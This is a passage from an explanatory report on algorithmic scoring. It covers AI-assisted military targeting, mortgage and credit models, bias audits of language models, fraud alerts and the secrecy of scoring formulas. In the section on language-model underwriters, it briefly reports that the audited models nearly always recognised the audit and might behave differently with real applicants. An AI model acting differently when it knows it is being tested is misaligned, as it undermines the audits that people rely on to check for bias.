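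The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission held that the US had been reckless because it deliberately aimed at the building without properly checking what it was, and considered reliance on outdated intelligence the most likely explanation. The White House and State Department rejected the report. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its legal case convincing.

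The US government has been slow to give its own account of the Iran school strike. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military inquiry had preliminarily found the US responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. In late June, President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the review had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

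People left the database out of date, kept the analyst's note in a separate system, cut the specialist staff, set the pace and approved the strike on the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently was not decisive in choosing this target. It remains unclear whether Maven proposed the school or only passed on an entry people had made years earlier.

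Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. This is a fair answer to the charge that Maven mistook a school for a base, but it doesn't address the effect of speed. An analyst working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake, though with several hours they might also have opened a recent satellite image.

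Choosing targets faster can lead to more wrong strikes even when the quality of the data and the accuracy of the software stay the same. Suppose one record in 200 is dangerously out of date. If staff choose 100 targets and a slow review catches nine in ten of the bad records, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.05. If they choose 1,000 targets and a hurried review catches only half of the bad records, the expected number is 2.5, or 50 times as many.

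After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a proposed target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. That would address one of the failures the officials listed, but only where the software has the right information. A check of the main database alone would still have missed the analyst's 2019 note. The new functions also do not replace the staff the Pentagon cut, and someone has to act on the warnings.

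### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi analysed American strikes in Somalia to try to find out whether targeting software makes civilian deaths more or less common overall, which one disastrous strike cannot show. Airwars and The Intercept published the analysis in November 2026. The US military had fought in Somalia for over a decade, mainly against the armed group Al Shabaab. Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, after developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The years before and after that date can therefore be clearly separated and compared.

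Civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven's introduction. Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, both of which its supporters claim. The finding is useful because Somalia was one of the places where an early benefit could have appeared.

It is much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before the algorithms arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes became much more frequent. More strikes usually kill more civilians, whatever software the planners use. Suppose 20 strikes kill four civilians in one period and 60 strikes kill nine in the next. Deaths have more than doubled, but deaths per strike have fallen from 0.20 to 0.15.

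Civilian deaths per strike can also give a false picture of whether the software helps. The rate may rise despite useful software if commanders are allowed to attack less certain targets or begin to strike in towns, and it may fall without any help from the software if they switch to remote camps. Better reporting by local journalists could also make it seem that more civilians died in later years.

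The main obstacle to measuring Maven's effect is that the US military keeps secret which strikes it aided. Analysts can compare the years before and after Maven's arrival, but not strikes with and without it. Maven may not have aided some strikes after December 2017, which would make any effect, good or bad, look smaller. Comparing the same years in a country where American forces had no access to Maven would help separate its effect from changes in policy, though the rules for strikes would have to be similar in both places.

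### The military case

Armies have practical reasons to want such software. A missile launcher may move within minutes of firing, so a slow decision can let it fire again. A large force also collects more video, radar data and written reports than its staff can review. Software that searches this material and puts it on one map might find a threat that people would miss, or a sign that a planned target is a school.

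Of the claims made for these systems, faster targeting has the best support. Emelia Probasco reported in a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that a US Army corps using Maven could do with about 20 people the targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Iran, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's figure averages one target every 86 seconds, though many people working in parallel could have spent longer on each.

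Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. O'Connor reports that former officials say Maven mostly did what its makers designed it to do. The war's failure to end quickly therefore reflects worse on the strategy than on Maven.

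Supporters can also point to the errors people make without such software. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes two American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike on people the military had misidentified killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The details of those strikes partly support the case for better software. The 2015 attack hit a hospital in Kunduz run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which had given American forces its coordinates. The aircraft's crew did not have the list that marked the hospital as protected. Software that automatically checked every proposed target against such a list could have prevented the attack. In 2021, though, drone operators had followed an aid worker's car through Kabul for hours and mistook harmless activity for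 preparations for a bombing. More footage didn't correct their mistake, and it isn't clear that software would have.

Evidence of human error does not show that software makes fewer errors. Kleinberg and colleagues tested an algorithm against judges' bail decisions, but no army has published a similar comparison for targets. Human analysts did better than software in the 2024 object-detection figures, and the Somalia analysis found no sign of a benefit. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

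The military's argument is strongest if analysts spend the time that software saves on more checking. If Maven reduces four hours of gathering files to ten minutes, they could use the remaining time to look at new images and search for signs of civilians. In Iran, the US used the time to strike more targets, after cutting most of the staff who specialised in checking for civilian harm. So the war is poor evidence about what the software could achieve in a slower campaign with a full staff.

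### Why armies seldom measure the errors

To calculate the software's precision, an army needs to know which strikes relied on it and who was really at the target. Armies often don't have records of both. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. When Airwars later asked about a man killed in one of the strikes, a military spokesperson replied that they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine-learning algorithms.

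If that answer is accurate, even investigators with full clearance could not calculate an error rate for the software. In principle, an army could fix this simply by keeping a permanent record, for every proposed target, of which algorithm contributed to it, what score or rank it received and what a human reviewer changed. The records could remain classified and still allow the army to find faults in its own system.

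Finding out who died is harder. The army that carried out a strike often doesn't control the ground, and a blast may leave no identifiable remains. Investigators outside the country face other obstacles, such as the internet blackout in Iran that Amnesty International had to work around after the Minab strike. That strike hit a school with known pupils and drew worldwide attention, yet the count was still incomplete months later. A strike on an isolated house may leave nobody to report what happened.

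Armies may also choose not to check whom their strikes killed. Abraham's sources said that for low-ranking suspects marked by Lavender, the Israeli army skipped its usual check after a bombing to save time. They said they did not know how many civilians each strike had killed or whether the suspect was among the dead. If the army then counts every dead man on the list as a militant, its records will seem to confirm the scores no matter how many were wrong. This resembles the feedback loop in policing, except that nobody can later correct the label by interviewing the person.

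Missed targets are even harder to detect. If software gives a real fighter a low score, an army may never learn who he was. It may identify a fighter the software missed after he takes part in an attack, but it can't calculate a false negative rate because it has no full list of fighters. An army may also notice attacks on its own troops sooner than deaths among civilians it cannot reach, so commanders may come to think a low score threshold for targeting is safer.

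There is little outside pressure to make up for these gaps. Claims of civilian harm often go to the military that carried out the strike, and the European Union's AI law exempts military systems. Militaries have a reason to classify which vehicles or habits raise a score, since an enemy who knew could avoid them. It is less clear why an error rate would have to be secret, because an enemy would learn little about how to escape detection from a figure such as 60% for all objects.

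An army could measure some of its targeting errors without visiting strike sites. It could give a separate team a random sample of proposed targets, some from software and some from analysts, without revealing the source of each. The team would check the targets against new images and other intelligence before anyone approved an attack. The reported test of Lavender was a crude version of this. A better test would include targets from the whole score range, be repeated whenever the threshold changed, and assess whether each person or building was a lawful target rather than whether it had some connection to the enemy.

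## How do lenders and banks score people, and what do complex models change?

Lenders can check their scores against records of who repaid, while police and armies seldom have comparable records of outcomes. The Fair Isaac Corporation, now FICO, introduced its first credit score in 1958, and its methods still shape lending decisions.

### How a scorecard works

A traditional credit score comes from a scorecard, which assigns points to each fact in a borrower's file and adds them up. Developers fit it to past loans, and the label is usually a payment at least 90 days late. A standard formula links the total to the odds of repayment:

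score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

Odds of 30 to 1 mean that 30 borrowers repay for every one who defaults, so the risk of default is 1 in 31, or 3.2%. The natural logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition, so adding a fixed number of points to a score always multiplies the odds by the same amount.

If a lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1, and every additional 20 points to double the odds, the factor is 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.85. The offset is then 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 501.9.

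| Score | Odds of repayment | Risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 7.5 to 1 | 11.8% |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% |

A fact that halves the odds of repayment, perhaps a recent missed payment, lowers the score by 20 points whatever else is in the file. But a 20-point drop raises the risk of default by 0.8 percentage points for a borrower who starts at 640, and by 5.5 percentage points for one who starts at 580.

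The lender can use the same odds to set its threshold. If it earns $200 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on a default, it needs 30 repaid loans to cover one default. It breaks even at 600 points and should refuse anyone below that.

A scorecard is an interpretable model if the points are public, but those behind the main American scores are not. FICO tells consumers that payment history makes up about 35% of its score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of accounts 10% each. VantageScore, which the three big American credit bureaus launched in 2006 as a rival, also publishes the broad factors and their relative importance. Neither company publishes the full formula, so a borrower cannot work out what a particular late payment cost. (SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, has redesigned its score to make it easier to follow.)

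A borrower also has more than one score. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) explains that scoring companies weigh the same facts differently and that the bureaus hold different records. Many lenders also build their own models, which combine a FICO or VantageScore number with facts such as income and debt. These models can be far more complex than a scorecard, and any error in the score the lender bought carries over into them.

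### The loan officers that scores replaced

Before statistical scoring, credit managers relied on what they called judgment or intuition. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, their judgments often included false assumptions about women's ability to manage money and about how having children would affect their earnings. Women usually needed a man to co-sign, even if they worked full-time or were the family's main earner. One aim of statistical scoring was to remove such prejudice.

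Early scoring systems did not end discrimination in lending, because lenders kept using sex and marital status as inputs until the Equal Credit Opportunity Act banned this in the 1970s. But a regulator can ban an input to a formula and then check that lenders have removed it, which is much harder to do with a loan officer's intuition.

Evidence from the mortgage market supports the case for automation, at least for approvals. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of a 2019 draft paper, reports that lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected Black and Latino applicants about 6% more often than comparable white ones, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white ones, even when the same loan officer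 at the same bank handled both. The gap was smaller where lenders used automated underwriting.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential records that show more of what lenders knew. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means, and race-blind software approved them less often. These differences explained most of the gap in refusals. Risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of the remaining one to two percentage points.

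So human prejudice now seems to account for a fairly small part of the gap in mortgage refusals. The larger part comes from the credit files, which depend partly on which loans people were offered and what lenders reported. In 2012 Wells Fargo settled with the US government after an investigation found that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers into risky subprime mortgages while offering better loans to similar white borrowers. People default more often on subprime loans than similar people do on ordinary ones, and the defaults then lower their scores. Payday lenders, who make small, expensive, short-term loans, seldom report repayments, but unpaid payday loans often reach the credit file.

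### Learning about the people a lender refused

Lenders call correcting for selective labels "reject inference". The simplest method is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same score. This fails if loan officers refused people for good reasons that the score leaves out, because those people are then riskier than approved applicants with the same score.

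Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used two better methods on American mortgages. One was to follow refused applicants through credit bureau records, which covered 50 million people, and see whether they fell behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan. The researchers counted payments at least 90 days late within two years. Counting a single missed card payment would have caught nearly everyone who might default on a mortgage, but also many people who had merely forgotten a bill.

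Their other method uses the timing of bank examinations. American regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in their local communities, and banks approve more loans just before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would have refused a few months earlier, so their repayments show how risky such people are. This works only for applicants close to the approval threshold, and provides little information about those no bank would approve.

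A lender can also approve a small random sample of applicants below its threshold. The extra defaults cost money, but the lender sees whether these applicants repay instead of having to assume it.

### Who gains from machine learning

When a lender replaces a simple model with a more flexible one, some applicants' estimated risk falls and others' rises. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used both kinds of model to predict defaults on US mortgages. The more flexible machine-learning model rated about 65% of white and Asian borrowers as less risky than the simple model did, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

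A smaller share of winners does not necessarily mean that a group has become more expensive to lend to on average. Suppose the old model gives everyone in two groups of 100 a 10% risk. The new model splits the first group into 80 people at 8% and 20 at 18%, and the second into 50 at 7% and 50 at 13%. The average risk is still 10% in both groups, but predicted risk falls for 80 people in the first and only 50 in the second.

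Machine learning could produce unequal effects in two ways. It may find real patterns that a simple model is too rigid to capture, or it may use other facts to infer a borrower's race, which the law keeps out of the inputs. Fuster and colleagues attributed the effects mainly to the first. If they are right, searching a model for hidden stand-ins for race would leave most of the difference in place.

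### Why thin files make worse scores

People who have borrowed little have what lenders call thin files, which give even a flexible model little to learn from, so their scores are less accurate. Blattner and Nelson found that VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC of 0.72 among mortgage applicants with only one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 among those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Overall, the AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

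An inaccurate score hurts good borrowers even if it is wrong equally often in both directions. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender combines the applicant's score with what it knows about the average applicant of that kind, and gives more weight to the score when the score is more reliable. Leaving aside everything else the lender knows, the estimate is

estimate = (w × score + v × group average) ÷ (w + v)

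where w is the weight on the score and v the weight on the average. Suppose the average is 600, the lender approves people at 640, and two applicants both score 660. For one with a long credit history the weights are 3 and 1, so the lender's estimate is 645 and it approves the loan. For one with a thin file the weights are 1 and 1. The estimate is then 630, and the lender refuses. The same arithmetic helps a thin-file applicant who scores below the average, so the noise moves credit from good borrowers to bad ones.

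Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better algorithm could narrow the gap in accuracy between minority and other applicants. They built their own models from the records of about 365,000 applicants, using ordinary regression, random forests and boosted trees. They fitted separate models for the two groups, then tried giving both groups equal influence on a shared model. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

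About half of the gap in accuracy arose because minority and low-income applicants had fewer accounts, shorter histories and more past defaults, all of which make later defaults harder to predict. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, and adding records of payday loans did not reduce it. One possible explanation is that poorer and minority workers have less stable incomes, so their first default more often follows a shock that lenders could not have predicted from any credit file.

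The researchers estimate that equally reliable scores would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. That estimate, unlike their direct measurements of accuracy, depends on their model of how lenders decide. They also describe a trap in which a person refused credit today has less of a record to show the next lender, much like the feedback loop in policing.

Lenders have tried to supplement sparse credit files with other data, such as utility bills, bank balances and web browsing. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind Apple's credit card, ran one such programme. Applicants with little credit history could let the bank see which Apple devices they had bought and how they had paid for them. Approved applicants got a credit limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the programme because the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

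### Race and the price of a loan

A lender can approve applicants fairly and still overcharge some of them. This is hard to test because lenders may legally charge riskier borrowers more. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by studying mortgages whose default risk is borne by someone other than the lender, either the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures them, or a government-sponsored mortgage company such as Fannie Mae, which guarantees them. Among borrowers of equal risk, Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher interest, at an estimated cost of more than $450 million a year.

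Fintech lenders, which take applications online and decide mostly by algorithm, had about the same price gap as other lenders on mortgages with a company guarantee. Their gap was smaller on FHA mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Together with the earlier evidence on refusals, this suggests that automation has done more to equalise who gets a mortgage than what they pay. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* also supports this, as it found slightly larger cost gaps under automated underwriting, although the overall cost gap was close to zero. Economists disagree about how much of the gap is unfair, partly because borrowers can pay an upfront fee to get a lower rate, and some groups may do so less often.

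Differences in refusal and default rates don't show whether lenders are biased, or in which direction. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues note that Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants are refused more often and also default more often when approved. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. In one group, half of the approved borrowers have a 2% risk and half have 8%, for an average of 5%. In another, half have 6% and half have 8%, for an average of 7%. The second group defaults more often, although the lender applied the same threshold to both.

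*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should earn about the same return after losses. The data came from an American fintech platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involvement. They were unusually complete, and included all the inputs to the platform's model and the repayments on 79,251 loans from 2019.

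| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

On this evidence, the platform charged Black borrowers too little for their risk and women too much. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest, and the platform had aimed for higher returns from them, so the pattern did not arise because it accepted lower returns from safer groups. Differences in how people shopped for loans did not explain the pattern either.

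The platform refused to share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same inputs. This model underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Adding race and sex corrected both errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that checked only the AUC would have missed them. The corrected model would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised it for women by 1.5 points. Using it would also have been illegal, because the law bars lenders from considering race or sex, even to make prices match risk.

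A model that ignores race can underestimate Black borrowers' risk, possibly because it lacks facts that affect repayment, such as whether a borrower has relatives who can help in an emergency. Another possible cause, which Blattner and Nelson explored in simulations, is noise in the scores. If one group defaults more often on average, its members with good scores will tend to be riskier than those noisy scores indicate, even if no bias is built into the model.

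The audit covers one lender and relies on estimates of race and sex based on names and addresses. It also tests only the prices of loans that borrowers took out, so a platform could refuse qualified Black applicants at random and still pass. The results do not contradict those of Bartlett and colleagues, who studied guaranteed mortgages, for which the lender's estimate of default risk should hardly matter.

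### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He alleged that the card's algorithm discriminated by sex. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was 10 times his wife's. In a post quoted by PaymentsJournal, he added, "Hard to get to a human for a correction though."

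Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. Within days it raised both women's limits to match their husbands', and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation. The regulator's staff analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. They found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of unlawful disparate impact, in which a neutral rule burdens one group more without a good business reason. (Federal agencies began to retreat from this second ground in 2025.)

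Lenders score individuals, so spouses who share their money can get different terms. The couples who complained had assumed the terms must be the same, but the spouses usually had different credit files. For example, only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other just one.

The bank could explain its decision in every case that the regulator asked about, citing facts such as credit scores, debts and missed payments, but it had not explained these decisions to its customers. A service agent could not tell Hansson why the two limits differed, and the bank made new cardholders wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit. The law required the bank to give reasons, in an adverse action notice, only when it refused credit, not when it set a low limit. The New York State Department of Financial Services concluded that better explanations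 could have prevented some of the confusion.

The investigation is strong evidence against the claim that the bank treated similar men and women differently, but it didn't test whether the credit characteristics themselves were fair to women. A wife whose husband's name is on every loan has less credit history, and a rule that favors longer histories will give her a lower limit even if she manages the household's money. The investigation also compared the bank's decisions but not its customers' repayments, so it could have missed a model that overestimates women's risk, a problem Coots and colleagues later found elsewhere.

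Goldman Sachs dropped the six-month wait, and Apple's website now lists the kinds of data used to make a decision. In 2020 the companies also began giving some refused applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled, and nearly 5,000 had received a card.

### Language models as underwriters

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seldom score loans on their own. According to *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), these models usually predict default less accurately than ordinary credit models when the data are a table of numbers. Language models are better with text, and a lender could use one to turn documents into inputs for a conventional model.

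Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave real mortgage applications to eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, varying only the applicant's credit score and stated race. GPT-4 Turbo, their main model, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants, and the gap was 13.3 points among those with low credit scores. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. Recommended interest rates were also 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

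Adding a single instruction, to "use no bias", eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates to 0.14 points. This remedy is easy to apply, but it means the result can depend heavily on a few words that a lender may leave out.

Lenders should not give a model an applicant's race, but Bowen and colleagues also found disparities when they replaced the stated race with names or cities associated with Black or white Americans.

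In a 2026 study, Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and tested them on three smaller models that anyone can download. The models approved applicants with Black and white names equally often, but their internal calculations still differed by race. In the main model, this difference grew from one stage of processing to the next but had no visible effect on the decision, so an audit of the decisions alone would not have found it.

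Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about loans, jobs and medical priority, again changing only names. They fixed 36 comparisons in advance. With that many, about two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a stricter standard, and none of the 36 met it. They also planted biases to check that their method could detect them, and it did.

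It is too early to conclude that newer models are fair. They nearly always identified an obvious audit as an audit, and may behave differently with real applicants. Being listed first also helped candidates as much as any demographic difference the study measured, so when a lender ranks applicants side by side, the order of their files could affect the result as much as their demographics.

### Fraud and money-laundering scores

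Banks score card payments for fraud risk, as well as scoring loan applications. Software compares each payment with the cardholder's usual amounts, shops, places and devices. If the score passes a threshold, the bank declines the payment or messages the customer to ask whether it is genuine. Banks have good data on which payments were fraudulent, because customers soon report payments they did not make. When a genuine payment is flagged, the disruption is usually brief, and the customer can correct the error by answering the message.

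Money-laundering checks work more slowly and out of the customer's sight. Software searches for patterns such as repeated cash deposits just below the amount a bank must report, or money that arrives and leaves within hours. Some banks use only fixed rules, and others add a machine-learning score that ranks the alerts. Each alert goes to an analyst, who closes it or sends the authorities a suspicious activity report. US law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report.

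People in the industry often say that more than 90% of money-laundering alerts are false, but banks rarely publish the counts behind such estimates. The figure is plausible because few customers launder money. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million customers do, and the software flags 80% of them and 2% of everyone else. It will flag 800 launderers and 19,980 other people, so about 96% of the alerts will be false.

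Even the bank cannot properly measure how accurate its alerts are. An alert normally counts as false when an analyst closes it and as correct when the analyst files a report, but a report only records a suspicion. Banks seldom hear whether it led to a conviction. A model trained on these labels learns to predict analysts' judgments, including the mistaken ones.

A bank may close an account after repeated alerts or reports, or because checking the customer costs more than the account earns. It loses very little by wrongly closing a small account, whereas a lender that refuses a good borrower loses the interest on the loan. If an account brings in $100 a year and the bank expects missing a launderer to cost $50,000 in fines and legal fees, it saves money by closing any account with more than a 1 in 500 chance of laundering. Among accounts right at that threshold, it would close 499 innocent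 customers' accounts for each launderer's.

When a bank closes an account after an alert, the customer may get a letter that gives no reason, and cannot correct a mistake without knowing about the alert. Nobody outside the banks knows how many closures began with a false alert.

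## Why are scoring methods kept secret, and do they need to be?

Apart from the legal ban on telling bank customers about money-laundering reports, most secrecy around risk scores is a choice by the companies and agencies that produce them. The critics' argument against it is short:

1. People should be able to check a decision that can cost them their freedom, a home or a loan.
2. The people a secret score affects cannot check it.
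3. A secret score should therefore not decide such things.

### What a prisoner could not check

In 2016 New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS rated him a high risk. Rodríguez found that staff had answered one of the questions about him wrongly. He couldn't show the board how much the mistake mattered, because the company that makes COMPAS kept the weights secret. The board released him at a later hearing.

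The law professor Rebecca Wexler discusses this case in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) and argues that courts should not let companies withhold trade secrets from defendants. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing a method, and a defendant is not a competitor. A protective order can also forbid the defendant's expert from sharing the method. Companies already disclose trade secrets under such orders in commercial lawsuits, often to competitors.

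An order of this kind let the defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, read the code of a program that New York City's crime laboratory used to match suspects to mixed DNA samples. He found that in some cases the program left data out of its calculation without the user knowing.

Hardly anyone disputes that people should be able to check a court's decision, since judges have to give reasons that a higher court can review. The principle is less convincing for fraud checks, because a warning gives a thief time to empty the account.

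People can measure a secret score's overall error rate without its formula, but they need more information to check an individual score. ProPublica measured COMPAS's error rates across thousands of defendants without the formula. To check whether his own score was right, Rodríguez needed the answers staff had entered and the weight of each one.

If the person scored can't check the score, that doesn't justify a ban either, because an expert or a regulator might check it instead. Wexler's remedy works in criminal cases, where defendants have lawyers and can ask a judge. Someone refused a phone contract has no lawyer or judge to turn to, and would need a published formula.

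### Investment, gaming, privacy and security

Companies argue that nobody would pay to develop and test a score that rivals could copy. This worry is most realistic for the simplest scores, such as the PSA, whose table anyone can copy in a few minutes. A charitable foundation paid for the PSA, so its developers did not need to sell the formula, but most companies have no such backer. The argument is weaker for credit bureaus, whose main asset is their records. A rival with the full formula of SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, would still lack its data on 68 million people.

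Another defence of secrecy is that people who know the formula will game it. This has happened with American credit scores. When a cardholder adds someone as an authorised user, that person can benefit from the card's good history, and by 2007 companies were selling strangers places on well-kept accounts. Suppose that of 1,000 borrowers with an old card, 970 repay and 30 default, a ratio of about 32 to 1. If 100 riskier people buy places on old cards and 20 of them default, the ratio for the whole group falls to 21 to 1, and the original borrowers look riskier than they are.

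FICO kept its formula secret at the time, but this did not prevent the trade, because buyers only had to know that the trick worked. FICO responded by changing how later versions of the score treat such accounts.

Secrecy also isn't needed to prevent gaming of inputs that people cannot change, such as their age or past convictions. If borrowers learn that paying on time raises their score and start to do it, the lender gains. Secrecy is most useful for inputs that are easy to change but have little effect on the outcome, such as the size of each cash deposit in a money-laundering check.

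Privacy is a poor reason for keeping a scoring formula secret, because the formula's weights contain nobody's records. In 2018 campaigners asked Germans to donate their credit files so that volunteers could reconstruct SCHUFA's method. SCHUFA called the campaign misleading and contrary to security and data protection. The campaign needed real people's files only because SCHUFA had not published the weights. Some complex models, however, store or memorise individual cases, and publishing them could expose people.

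The security argument is strongest for armies and border agencies, but secrecy can also protect a method that doesn't work. The US Transportation Security Administration trained officers to watch airport passengers for behaviours on a secret list, add up points for them and pull aside anyone whose total passed a threshold. The list, which leaked in 2015, included exaggerated yawning. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reviewed the research on such signs and found that people who rely on them detect deception no better or only slightly better than chance. The auditors published this finding without revealing the list.

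### Does secrecy buy accuracy?

Hiding a formula doesn't change its predictions. Secrecy could improve accuracy indirectly, by protecting revenue that pays for better data or by allowing developers to use inputs that people would game if they knew about them. COMPAS shows no sign of being more accurate because of secrecy, since a public formula with two inputs matched its accuracy.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues more broadly in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes when data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age and earlier arrests, although many people assume they must be less accurate. A "black box" is a model that is either secret or too complex to follow. When outcomes are hard to predict, many different models perform about equally well, as the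 78 points systems in Catalonia did. A set that large probably includes a simple model, but this isn't guaranteed, so developers have to search for one.

Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues built a program for that search, which they describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists* (2018). It looks for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

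With λ = 0.005, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by more than half a percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the program can discard most without testing them. Suppose the best list so far has a value of 0.360. If another list's first two rules already misclassify 35.5% of all cases, its value is at least 0.365 however it continues, because later rules apply only to people the earlier ones did not cover. The program can therefore reject every list that starts with those two rules. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list it could build from the same facts is better.

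For Broward County, the program produced a list that predicts a new arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The rule list predicts arrest only for people who match one of its rules, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can see which rule applied and correct a wrong count of offences. A judge can also see that the list predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, and may find this unacceptable. COMPAS could do something similar without the judge knowing.

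Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the data. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker found people in the Broward records who had long criminal histories but low COMPAS scores for violence. Nobody outside the company can tell whether staff typed in the wrong facts or the formula gives those histories little weight.

Long questionnaires give staff more chances to make mistakes. If staff get 1% of answers wrong at random, about 75% of completed 137-question COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, compared with 9% of forms with the PSA's nine facts. The risk is lower for any one COMPAS score, because each score uses only some of the answers. Equivant reports six inputs for its general risk scale, so about 6% of those scores would have at least one wrong input.

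Equivant's secrecy may have hurt the company too. Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that ProPublica found an effect of race, after allowing for age and criminal record, partly because it made a wrong assumption about how COMPAS treats age. Equivant could have shown whether the assumption was wrong by publishing the formula.

Interpretable models have also done well in credit scoring. In 2018 FICO gave researchers anonymized data on home-equity borrowers and challenged them to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read in full, and it was about as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried.

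Complex models are clearly more accurate than simple ones with images, sound and free text. A single pixel means nothing, so nobody can write a short list of rules that finds a truck in drone footage. Complex models can also be more accurate with tables, especially large ones in which the effect of one fact depends on others, as boosted trees were in the New York bail study. Even a small gain may be worthwhile for a lender. One that makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $6,000 on each default would save $600,000 if a complex model avoided 100 more defaults. But much of the harm from a model that nobody can check falls on the applicants.

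Rudin proposes that no one use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would make organisations report the accuracy of the best interpretable model they could build. A court or regulator could then see how much more accurate the black box was and decide whether the gain justified the complexity.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

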